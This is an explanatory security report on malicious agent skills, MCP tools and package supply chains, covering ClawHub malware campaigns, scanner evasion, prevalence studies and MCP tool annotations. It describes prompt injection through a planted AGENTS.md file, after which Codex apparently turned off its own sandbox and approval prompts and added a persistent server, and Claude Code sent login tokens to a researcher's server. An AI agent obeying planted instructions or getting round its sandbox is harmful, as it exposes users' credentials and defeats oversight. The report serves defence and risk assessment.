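On Macs, many of the skills led to a program called Atomic Stealer, which took files, saved browser passwords, Telegram chats, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version of the main campaign installed a program that recorded what the user typed. A few skills stole data themselves. One weather assistant fetched real forecasts while copying the file where OpenClaw stored the user's keys for paid AI services.

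In the main campaign, the attackers relied on users to install the malware themselves. A typical skill came with hundreds of lines of plausible documentation. In a "prerequisites" section, the attackers claimed that the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program, which was the malware. On a Mac, the malware then asked for the system password. A Mac victim therefore gave permission three times, by installing the skill, running the helper and typing the password. Antiy CERT believes that technical users were especially vulnerable because they are used to installing extra components to make AI tools work.

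Requiring the agent to ask before running a command would have given weak protection here, because the user already believed the command was a normal part of the setup. Antivirus software did little better. When VirusTotal examined "Yahoo Finance", a skill from the most active account, no antivirus program flagged it, since the package contained almost no code. The harm came from a download specified in the skill's instructions.

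### Screening and what it missed

At first, ClawHub's operators removed malicious skills by hand. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills, and ClawHub hid any skill that three users had reported. These measures were easy to get around. On 3 February, ClawHub removed a malicious skill named "clawhub" that had 7,743 downloads. Later that day the attacker had a replacement up under a nearly identical name, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*.

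ClawHub then began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of those it judged malicious. VirusTotal had recently added a language model that reads a skill's instructions and scripts together and summarises what they do, which suits this kind of attack better than searching for known malware.

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

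| Skill | What it did | How it got past screening |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistants for the trading site TradingView | Led to a program that steals data from Macs | One had a "Pass" and the other had no verdict |
| omnicogg | Led to Atomic Stealer | 22 MB of meaningless text made its file too large for many scanners |
| money-radar | Gave financial advice that always used the publisher's paid referral links | It contained no conventional malware |
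| letssendit | Had agents pool cryptocurrency for a token that its operator could buy first at the lowest price | It contained no conventional malware |

The TradingView skills are the most worrying because their fake prerequisite closely followed the original campaign's pattern. The attackers changed the server and the data-stealing program but kept the method. Although another security company had publicly described omnicogg in March, omnicogg was still available in mid-May.

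The scanners' failure rate can't be calculated from these five skills without knowing how many others they stopped. Unit 42 also has a commercial interest, since Palo Alto Networks sells products, including Koi's software, that protect against such skills. But ClawHub accepted the findings, deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. In June it added a third scanner, from NVIDIA.

### Cloned skills on skills.sh

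In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported a campaign on a different marketplace, Vercel's skills.sh. The attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the copies were harmless at first. Once the copies had many installations, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and send them away. As with Plugin4Shell, users could receive a different version from any that had been checked.

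Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports more than 1.7 million displayed installs for one family of skills. Zenity reached this total by adding the install counters of many related skills, and, like npm's download counts, it does not measure the number of users. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but copies already on users' computers remained.

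skills.sh had seemed the safer marketplace. In February, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, scanned its 100 most popular skills and found no critical problems, though they warned that attackers can inflate download counts. By March it was using scanners from three outside companies. Yet Zenity (2026) says that one malicious skill went undetected for months on a leading registry, passed 250,000 installs and entered the top 150.

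Zenity offers a free service that runs a skill in a sandbox with fake passwords as bait and records what the agent does. This can expose a skill that fetches its harmful instructions from the web, which a scanner that only reads the files might miss. The service would not have exposed the cloned skills while they were still harmless, so it would have to test each skill again after every change.

### How many skills are malicious

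Koi's 12% figure comes from one marketplace in the worst week of an attack. Three academic teams have since examined much larger collections of skills, and each confirmed malicious ones using its own method.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. When run in a sandbox, 762 of these did something suspicious, and two reviewers then confirmed 157 as deliberately harmful. Wang and colleagues used a scanner that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, scripts and settings. It flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 after reading them. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills and reviewed 359 that their methods had flagged. They found 82 malicious skills that posed as something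 harmless and 49 whose malicious purpose was obvious, some with words like "stealer" in their titles.

| Study | Skills examined | Source | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | ClawHub | Malicious skills found in an audit | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Mainly ClawHub, including removed skills | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 | 1.9% |
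| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | Seven registries, including ClawHub | Flagged skills that reviewers judged malicious | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Two registries, without ClawHub | Deliberate harm seen in a sandbox and confirmed by reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | Three registries, including ClawHub | Malicious skills that hid their purpose | 82 | 0.06% |

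The choice of marketplace explains a good part of the range. Of the 400 skills that Wang and colleagues confirmed, 230 came from ClawHub, which supplied less than a quarter of their collection. The confirmed skills made up about 0.6% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 0.13% for the other six registries combined. That lower rate is close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found without ClawHub.

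The share of malicious skills also depends on when it is measured, because ClawHub grew so fast. It had more than 10,700 skills by mid-February and more than 30,000 in March. Even if nobody had removed any of the 341 malicious skills that Koi found, they would have made up only about 1% of the marketplace by then.

The share of skills counted as malicious can change several-fold depending on the definition. Besides the 131 skills they called malicious, Etteib and colleagues found 80 security-testing tools that could do harm in the wrong hands, and their reviewers could not agree on another 121. Counting all of these as malicious would raise the share from 0.06% to 0.25%. money-radar would be hard to classify under most definitions, since referral links are common on the web and the harm lay in presenting them as impartial advice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found critical-level warnings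 in 534 skills, or 13.4% of those they scanned, which is easy to mistake for a malware rate. They had confirmed only 76 of the 534 as malicious, partly because they had no time to review the rest.

All these counts exclude anything the scanners missed. Liu and colleagues ran each candidate for at most 60 seconds at a time, so they describe their 157 as a lower bound. Etteib and colleagues focused on written instructions and mostly left out attacks hidden in scripts. Results can also be hard to repeat. Wang and colleagues could still obtain only 57 of Liu's 157 skills, and when they ran Liu's published scanner on those, it detected six. About 0.3% is a reasonable working figure for a mixed collection, but the true rate could well be higher.

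That figure also isn't a particular user's chance of installing a malicious skill. A company that picked 20 skills at random from such a collection would have about a 6% chance of getting at least one malicious skill, but people don't pick at random, and attackers work to get their skills into the popular lists.

### False alarms and the base rate

When malicious skills are rare, even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 0.3%, or 300, are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 270 malicious skills and 997 of the 99,700 harmless ones, so only 21% of its 1,267 alarms will be real.

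The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is called the base rate. In a test set where half of the skills are malicious, the same scanner would have a precision of 99%. Because precision depends on the base rate, high precision in such a test is weak evidence of how the scanner will perform on a real marketplace.

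The precision of the scanner built by Wang and colleagues fell from 95% on a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills to 65% on the large collection. They attribute the drop to the rarity of malicious skills, but rarity alone would have lowered precision much further. The scanner wrongly flagged 5 of the 100 harmless skills in the test, and at that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in the large collection instead of 220. The harmless skills in the test were popular ones, which perhaps do more complicated things than the average skill and so look more suspicious.

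*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared existing scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to the imaginary marketplace of 100,000 skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught in the test | Harmless skills flagged in the test | Malicious skills found, out of 300 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 65 | About 100 |
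| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 86 | About 2,000 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% | 260 | About 15,500 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full version | 98.4% | 23.4% | 295 | About 23,400 |

The two scanners that find most of the malicious skills use language models to judge a skill's purpose. They also flag many harmless skills, because installing a helper or asking for an access key can be a normal step or part of an attack. A marketplace that blocked everything they flag would lose a large part of its catalogue.

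These projections are rough. The harmless skills in the test were the most downloaded on ClawHub, so the false-alarm rates might be lower for simpler skills. The harmless skills had also passed ClawHub's own screening, which included VirusTotal, and this partly explains VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate. The researchers generated most of the malicious skills themselves to cover many kinds of attack, including kinds that are still rare in practice.

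### Why a screened marketplace is still default-allow

On real malicious skills alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 that Guo and colleagues had collected from ClawHub. Two accounts had published 81% of these, and most of the skills used the same trick, a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole passwords or keys directly.

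Screening is therefore good at removing skills that belong to a known campaign. In Liu and colleagues' study, one attacker had produced 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, all containing the same 26 lines of text. Searching for those lines would have removed more than half of the total, with few false alarms.

But a marketplace that works this way is still default-allow. It offers every skill that its scanners don't flag, and the scanners' rules and past findings act as a denylist. The copy of the "clawhub" skill was available because nobody had yet added its new name to the denylist. A default-deny policy would have refused it even without that entry. A "Pass" on ClawHub means only that the scanners found nothing, as the TradingView skill showed.

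Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that marketplaces block any skill with a critical-level warning until a person has reviewed it. By their figures, reviewers would have had to read 534 of the 3,984 skills. Guo and colleagues report 500 new skills a day for the major platforms, and at that pace the same share would mean 67 reviews a day. The other 87% of skills would still go straight to users.

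A company with its own allowlist has a much easier task because it needs far fewer skills. On a large marketplace, the full version of Sentry's scanner might raise 23,400 false alarms, which would make it unusable as an automatic block. If the company has 20 candidate skills, the same scanner would wrongly flag about five, and somebody can read five skills in an afternoon. The company can also refuse any skill that involves an unexplained download, without worrying about being unfair to an honest publisher. It would still have to pin the versions it approves, since Zenity's cloned skills would probably have passed this review when they first appeared.

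## The Downloads-folder case: agents that install software on their own

A company that reviews a shortlist of skills assumes that people install the software, but an agent may also install software that nobody requested. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a coding agent on a customer's computer that tried to install a malicious npm package its user had not asked for. Forever Security, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, blocked the installation and reproduced the attack on an isolated virtual machine.

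### The planted instruction file

Developers often put a text file called AGENTS.md in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work there, such as which tests to run. Agents read it when they start and follow it as if the user had written it. The agent on the customer's computer had started in the Downloads folder, which contained an AGENTS.md file that nobody at the company had put there. Most of the text looked like routine engineering guidelines, but it included an instruction near the end to install a package called function-color. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that the file's length and dull tone helped the attack, because agents refuse a short request to install such a package.

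Nobody knows how the file arrived. An attacker may have used a web page like the one Forever Security built, which could save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default and only show a notification, while Brave asks the user first, according to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*.

Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but an agent can read a downloaded text file without any such check. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder the user trusts. But the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there, and it stays trusted whatever files arrive later, which is the same weakness as approving a tool by name.

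### The tests on Codex and Claude Code

Forever Security's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, opened Codex in a Downloads folder containing the original file and gave it an ordinary task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex added a new MCP server to its own settings and then ran the attacker's installation command. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) and VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) both report the percentage without the number of attempts. If there were few attempts, the percentage is imprecise. For example, 19 successes in 20 attempts would fit a true rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%.

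Codex's sandbox was on and blocked network access, so the installation could not run inside it. According to KIberblick, Codex then started a second process with the sandbox and approval prompts turned off. Forever Security says the model itself wrote the option that turned them off, while David says the planted file told it to. Both could be true. Either way, the sandbox did not contain Codex, because Codex could start another process outside it.

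The settings that Codex changed apply to the whole computer. Suppose an employee opens the office assistant in the Downloads folder to rename some invoices, and the assistant follows a file like this one. When the employee opens the assistant in a different folder a week later, it will start the attacker's server again. The employee never chose to add a tool, and deleting the planted file would not remove the server. VPNLab.io advises users to remove such settings by hand and replace their login tokens, which keep them signed in.

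For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own instruction file, which presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. In about half the attempts, Claude Code saved the change and began sending its requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server. They then used the token to act as the user. From the next session on, their server could also answer in place of Anthropic's model and request tool calls. An attacker running such a server would not need to install a new tool, because they could use the ones the agent already has.

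Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like this, and it often refused to make it. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool than Codex, but the two percentages can't be compared directly because the files and the requested actions were different.

Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. This is a share of customers, not of people or sessions. Companies that pay to monitor their agents may also use them more than other companies do.

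### The vendors' response

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had responded publicly by 2 November, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Both companies already advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever Security argues that the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended.

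That describes fairly well how the agents read the file, but it describes what they did next less well. A vendor could keep instruction files and still require a person's approval before an agent changes the settings for later sessions or starts a process without a sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about programs that can change their own access rules applies here, because Codex could also have edited an allowlist kept in the same settings file.

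### Packages and skills that do not exist

An agent can also install the wrong package without a planted file. Language models sometimes name software packages that do not exist, an error that researchers call package hallucination. Usually the installation fails. But npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python, let anyone with an email address publish a package without review. An attacker can look for a name that models often invent, publish malware under it and wait for an agent to install it. Security writers call this "slopsquatting".

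Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large study of the problem at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates from 3.6% to 5.0%. The best of these models only matched the best from 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, now did about as well as the others.

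In November 2026, Churilov checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names, or roughly 1%, had become packages. At least one contained malware, though Churilov did not inspect most of them. If models invent 4% of the packages they name, and someone registers 1% of those names, about one package mention in 2,500 leads to a package that did not exist six months earlier.

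An attacker could improve on those odds by choosing names that models repeat. All five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov's list of them was accidentally public for six months, but only one was registered as a package, and it was empty. Attackers do not seem to be exploiting these repeated names systematically so far. Registered names can still be dangerous, because the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

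Churilov tested models that could not look anything up and notes that searching a registry first could eliminate the errors. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), however, eight models, some very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named, and giving them retrieved information before they answered reduced this only to 11.5%.

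Agents invent the names of skills even more often. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked four models and eight agent configurations to recommend skills in response to 15,000 prompts. On average, 36.9% of the names the agents gave did not exist in any registry or on GitHub. Most of the systems could search the web, but the invented names were often generic phrases or the names of familiar products, so a search found plenty of results without showing that a skill of that name existed.

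| Study | What the models named | Systems tested | Share invented | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Packages | 16 models from 2023 and 2024 | 5.2% commercial, 21.7% open-source | All mentions |
| Churilov | Packages | 5 models from 2025 and 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% | All mentions |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Python packages | 8 models, some very small | 24.7% | All mentions |
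| Yuan and colleagues | Skills | 4 models and 8 agent configurations | 6.5% to 62.0% | Distinct names |

The last row can't be compared directly with the others. Yuan and colleagues counted each distinct name once, so a real skill that an agent recommended a hundred times carried no more weight than a name it invented once. Their prompt for questions taken from online forums also told the models they had "deep knowledge" of available skills, which may have encouraged guessing. The rate was 43.1% on those questions, many of which had no matching skill, but it was still 29.4% when the prompt described a real skill.

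Retrieving real skills before answering cut the average rate from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-defended agent named the right skill only about one time in six. It was safe mainly because it usually gave no answer. An office assistant with this defence would usually fail to find a real PDF skill, though it would rarely install an invented one.

### Real names that lead to the wrong code

An agent can load the wrong tool even when it uses a real tool's name. The NSA describes MCP runtimes that automatically look up a tool's name in public registries or among local programs. Attackers have used matching names to make these runtimes load hostile code. Many clients also have no way to specify which of two tools with the same name to use, so a tool from one server can replace a tool from another. An allowlist that contains only tool names would permit both, so each entry would also need to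 identify the server.

Marketplaces that search for the closest match create a similar opening. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) explains that if a skill's name is already taken on ClawHub, an attacker can publish another skill that competes with it in search results. The agent may then install the attacker's skill even though the user asked for the real one. Outdated documentation can have the same effect. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found references to unclaimed names on 120 websites, in the llms.txt files that websites publish for language models to read.

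A skill can also choose where other software comes from. *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies*, from the security company SentinelOne, describes a demonstration using a plugin from an unofficial marketplace that included a skill for managing dependencies. When the developer asked Claude Code to install a common Python library, the skill redirected the installation to a source under the attacker's control. The altered library worked normally, so the developer would have had little reason to suspect it. Once the plugin was installed, the skill could influence every later installation.

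### Four defences compared

An internal package mirror is a company server that holds copies of approved packages. The agent installs from the mirror instead of from npm or PyPI. A company can also impose a waiting period on new releases, stop the agent from editing its own settings, or require a person to approve each installation. The table covers the case where the mirror contains only reviewed packages and the agent can't download software from anywhere else.

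| Case | Internal mirror | Waiting period | No write access to settings | Approval for each installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted file and Codex | Stops the package but not the settings change | Probably no help | Stops the server from loading in later sessions | Stops the package if the person refuses |
| Invented package name | Stops it | Helps only if someone finds the malware in time | No help | Helps only if the person investigates the package |
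| Two tools with the same name | Stops downloads from public registries, but not confusion between connected servers | Helps only against recently published tools | Helps only if the attack changes the settings | Helps only if the prompt shows the source |
| Skill that redirects an installation | Stops it | Probably no help | No help | Helps only if the prompt shows the source |

The mirror does best because it is a default-deny policy for packages. If a model invents a package name, the mirror has nothing under that name, so the installation fails even if an attacker has registered the name on npm. Some mirrors instead fetch any package on request and keep a copy, and these would let the attacker's package through. Blocking other download sites is just as important, since the skill in SentinelOne's demonstration could otherwise bypass the mirror. But a mirror would not have protected the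 login token in the Claude Code test, which involved no package.

The NSA similarly recommends that organisations run MCP servers locally where possible and list them in an internal registry. Under either arrangement, the office assistant cannot use a PDF converter until someone adds one.

A waiting period works best against malware that people discover quickly. On 29 October 2026, someone published an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to anoni.net. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. A one-day wait would have blocked the altered version, but checking the publisher would not have helped because it came from Anthropic's verified account. By contrast, function-color belonged to a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years. A waiting period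 also does little against downloads from outside the registry, where the attacker may control the stated release date.

Protecting the agent's settings would have addressed the most persistent part of the Codex attack. The protection has to come from outside the agent, because its sandbox rules don't apply to a process that runs outside the sandbox. If only an administrator's account can change the settings file, a process running as the employee can't add a server to it. The protection must also cover settings stored in project folders, because Claude Code saved the change there in Forever Security's test. Employees then can't add servers themselves either, so someone has to handle their requests.

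How well an approval prompt protects users depends on what it shows and who reads it. KIberblick credits Claude Code's prompt with stopping the attack in half of the attempts, but warns that users who approve everything automatically lose this protection. Yuan and colleagues note that prompts for skills often show only a name, and that people tend to approve what their own agent recommends. An employee asked to approve function-color would see a name that could plausibly belong to a harmless package. If the prompt also gave the download source, the package's age and the file that requested it, the employee would at least have reason to ask why renaming invoices required new software.

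## Judging the risk of an unfamiliar tool: annotations in the Model Context Protocol

An approval prompt can show where a tool comes from and how old it is, but the person reading it also needs to know what the tool can do. So does an administrator deciding whether to add a PDF converter to the company's mirror. MCP partly addresses this with tool annotations, which are labels that a tool's author uses to declare how it behaves. A runtime can use them to decide when to ask a person before a call. But a malicious author can write false labels, and many honest authors write none.

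### The four annotations and their defaults

The March 2025 revision of MCP added tool annotations. They consist of a display title and four true-or-false fields, any of which the tool's author may omit.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if missing | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt if true |
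| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add to them | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False | Retry a failed call if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | Check its results for untrusted text if true |

The defaults are cautious. A client that follows them assumes an unlabelled tool may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world, even if it only returns today's date. An honest author would mark a PDF converter as not read-only, because it creates a file. If the converter runs on the user's computer and never overwrites anything, the author could also mark it as non-destructive and closed-world.

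"Destructive" has a narrower meaning in the protocol than in everyday speech. The maintainers contrast it with "additive" and advise tool authors to set `destructiveHint` to false for additive operations. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so an honest author could label an email tool non-destructive, even though nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a documentation page for one of the official software kits, puts the rule more strongly, saying that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

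### The case for annotations and the main objection

In a March 2026 blog post, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers described what they think annotations are good for. A company that runs its own MCP servers knows who wrote the annotations, so it can let read-only tools run freely and require confirmation for destructive ones. It can't rely on annotations from an unknown server in this way. Annotations can also feed a policy engine, software that applies a company's rules to each tool call. For example, the engine might block open-world tools once the agent has read private data. The maintainers argue that the annotations don't have to be perfectly reliable if the engine checks them against other information.

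Developers raised this objection when they first discussed the proposal. MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title. The compromise was to call all annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

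The maintainers concede most of this. They write that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox. Whether unreliable labels are still useful remains in dispute, but the answer depends on what the label claims. Acting on an unknown server's warning that a tool is destructive leads, at worst, to an unnecessary prompt, while acting on its assurance that a tool is read-only could lose the user's files. A runtime can therefore use untrusted labels to add restrictions, but not to remove them.

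Few products were this careful in March. According to the maintainers, most clients assumed that the user trusted every installed server. Installation is a weak basis for trust when an agent can install a server by itself, as Codex did in the Downloads-folder case.

### How many tools have labels

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured how often MCP tools come with annotations. On 22 August 2026 the official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 that come from npm and run on the user's own computer, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or giving it a password. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations.

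The unlabelled share was lower, at 41.5%, in a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers. The random sample covers less than a third of the registry and leaves out 53 servers that needed credentials. Those may include many of the servers that connect to email accounts and databases, where labels matter most.

Every server in the sample that offered tools labelled either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122 servers). A missing label therefore probably reflects the server author's habits and is weak evidence of a particular tool's risk.

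For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested the tool list from all 9,234 remote servers in the registry in July 2026 and received 98,291 tools from 4,838 of them. Only 26.0% of the tools had no annotations, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools and annotated every one. Without that publisher, the share without annotations was 47.2%, much closer to Afsar's figure.

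Just 3.1% of the remote tools were labelled destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this figure is low because developers leave destructive tools unlabelled, not because few tools are destructive. The researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and had language models read the code of selected tools. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own, though the sample leaves a wide margin of error, from 43% to 88%.

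### What the cautious defaults would cost

A runtime that applied the defaults strictly would have to ask a person before using any unlabelled tool. In Afsar's sample, that means at least 59% of tools, not counting labelled tools that declare a risk. If the company trusted none of the publishers, the runtime would have to ask before using any tool in the sample.

Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source runtimes (25 applications and 16 kits for building agents) handle an ordinary MCP call by default. In 32 of them, the call needs no approval. In 39, a destructive label makes no difference, because the runtime either asks for approval anyway or never asks. Codex is an exception, since it skips the prompt if a tool is labelled read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. VS Code normally asks, but it skips the prompt for tools marked read-only and for servers that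 run in a sandbox. Under either rule, a dishonest server could avoid the prompt by mislabelling its tool, so safety depends mostly on the user's decision to connect the server.

To see what stricter rules would do, Yao and colleagues paired each sampled tool with each application. They calculated how often calls would need a person's approval if every application required it for all tools except those labelled read-only or non-destructive.

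| Share of tool and application pairs | Current defaults | Ask unless labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive tool runs without enforced approval | 60.7% | 5.4% |
| User must approve a tool that is not destructive | 32.5% | 82.6% |

The stricter rule would catch nearly all the destructive tools in the sample, but it would also interrupt the user for about five in six of the others. Those others are not typical harmless tools, because they entered the sample only after a simple program flagged something about them, such as a verb in the name, as a sign of destructive behavior. The percentages also count pairs rather than calls, so a tool that staff use all day has the same weight as one that nobody uses. Even so, the rule has a clear drawback, since an employee who sees that many prompts may start approving them unread. Yao and colleagues measured only whether the runtime prompts the user.

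Reliable labels would reduce the interruptions, which is the best practical argument for annotations. They would also give developers a reason to label their tools as safe. The remaining 5.4% in the table are destructive tools labeled as non-destructive. The share rises to at least 10.6% across all 41 runtimes when Yao and colleagues add destructive tools that their program had missed. Some of those labels may be defensible, because the models sometimes counted reversible actions as destructive, and because MCP's definition of "destructive" doesn't clearly cover sending a message.

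### When the description does not match the code

The rule about trusted servers deals with dishonest server authors, but honest ones also make mistakes. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools, from 2,214 servers written in Python, with what the tools' code did. They gave a language model each tool's description and relevant code, then asked once whether the two agreed and once whether they conflicted, because the wording of the question affects the answer. If the two answers contradicted each other, a third query decided the result.

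The method flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total, and 35% of servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 11.3% of tools had no description to compare. Human reviewers found 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools and 5 missed mismatches among 200 that had passed. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true number of mismatches is roughly 2,200.

Most of the mismatches are not dangerous. The most common kind, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the tool could do. Other tools did a different job from the one described, such as a tool described as giving local weather forecasts that looked up exchange rates instead. Undeclared side effects, such as changing a file's permissions or uploading the user's query, matter most for security. They made up 24.8% of cases, or about 2.5% of all the tools.

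Shi and colleagues studied descriptions, not annotations, so their figures are not an error rate for annotations. But a tool's author who forgets to mention an upload in the description could easily overlook it when filling in `openWorldHint`. A company therefore has good reason to check annotations even when it trusts the publisher's honesty. In the study, 8.3% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so anyone who finds one wrong description should look closely at the server's other tools.

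### The shift towards tools that act

For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model. Human experts agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

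Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, but their share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Stein estimated use from package downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and assumed that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. Nobody knows how often agents called the tools. As with postmark-mcp, automatic downloads may inflate the counts, so the direction of the change is more believable than the exact percentages.

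Much of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Tools for such open-ended environments rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Annotations suit these tools poorly because an agent can use the same browser tool to read a train timetable or to order a printer. The tool's author has to label it for the worst case, so a runtime that follows the label will ask the user to confirm both. Stein notes that narrow tools are easier to govern, because a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and risk.

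### Five dimensions of a tool's risk

Four true-or-false labels omit much of what a company needs to know. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that MCP has no field for the sensitivity of the data a server may handle, and that clients don't check this before sending data. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels. According to Model Context Protocol, the interest group formed to discuss such proposals can only make recommendations.

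A fuller classification covers what the tool does, whether its effects are reversible, what data it can reach, who can supply its input and where its output can go.

It is safest to start by rating a tool according to the most harmful thing it can do. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes this rule and allows a lower rating only for narrowly defined kinds of call. A call doesn't qualify just because it contains no obviously dangerous word. For instance, a database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call functions that do more than read.

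*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. It rates notifying a customer as hard to reverse and filing a regulatory report as irreversible. Cancelling an action doesn't always undo its consequences. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. Reversibility can also depend on the details of the call. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) treats creating a calendar event as reversible, but gives it a higher severity level if the event includes someone outside the organisation.

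**Data access.** A tool that reads one invoice and a tool that reads the whole customer database may both be read-only. The risk depends on all the data the tool's current permissions let it open, even if the task needs less.

A tool's inputs may come from an employee's request, or the model may fill them in after reading an email or web page that a stranger wrote. Yao and colleagues tested this with an agent that managed notes. The user asked it to list the notes and delete an old draft. The read-only listing tool returned the titles along with a planted instruction to delete the tax records too. Four inexpensive models followed the planted instruction in 479 of 960 runs, while a fifth model never did. Some versions of the deletion tool ran only if the call included a confirmation value, but the models could supply that value themselves. When the planted text didn't mention the value, they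 still supplied it in 127 of 169 attempted deletions.

A tool's output may stay in the model's context, be saved to a local file or be sent to another company's computer. The `openWorldHint` annotation partly captures this difference, but it has the same value for a tool that downloads exchange rates and a tool that uploads customer records.

### Four grades of evidence

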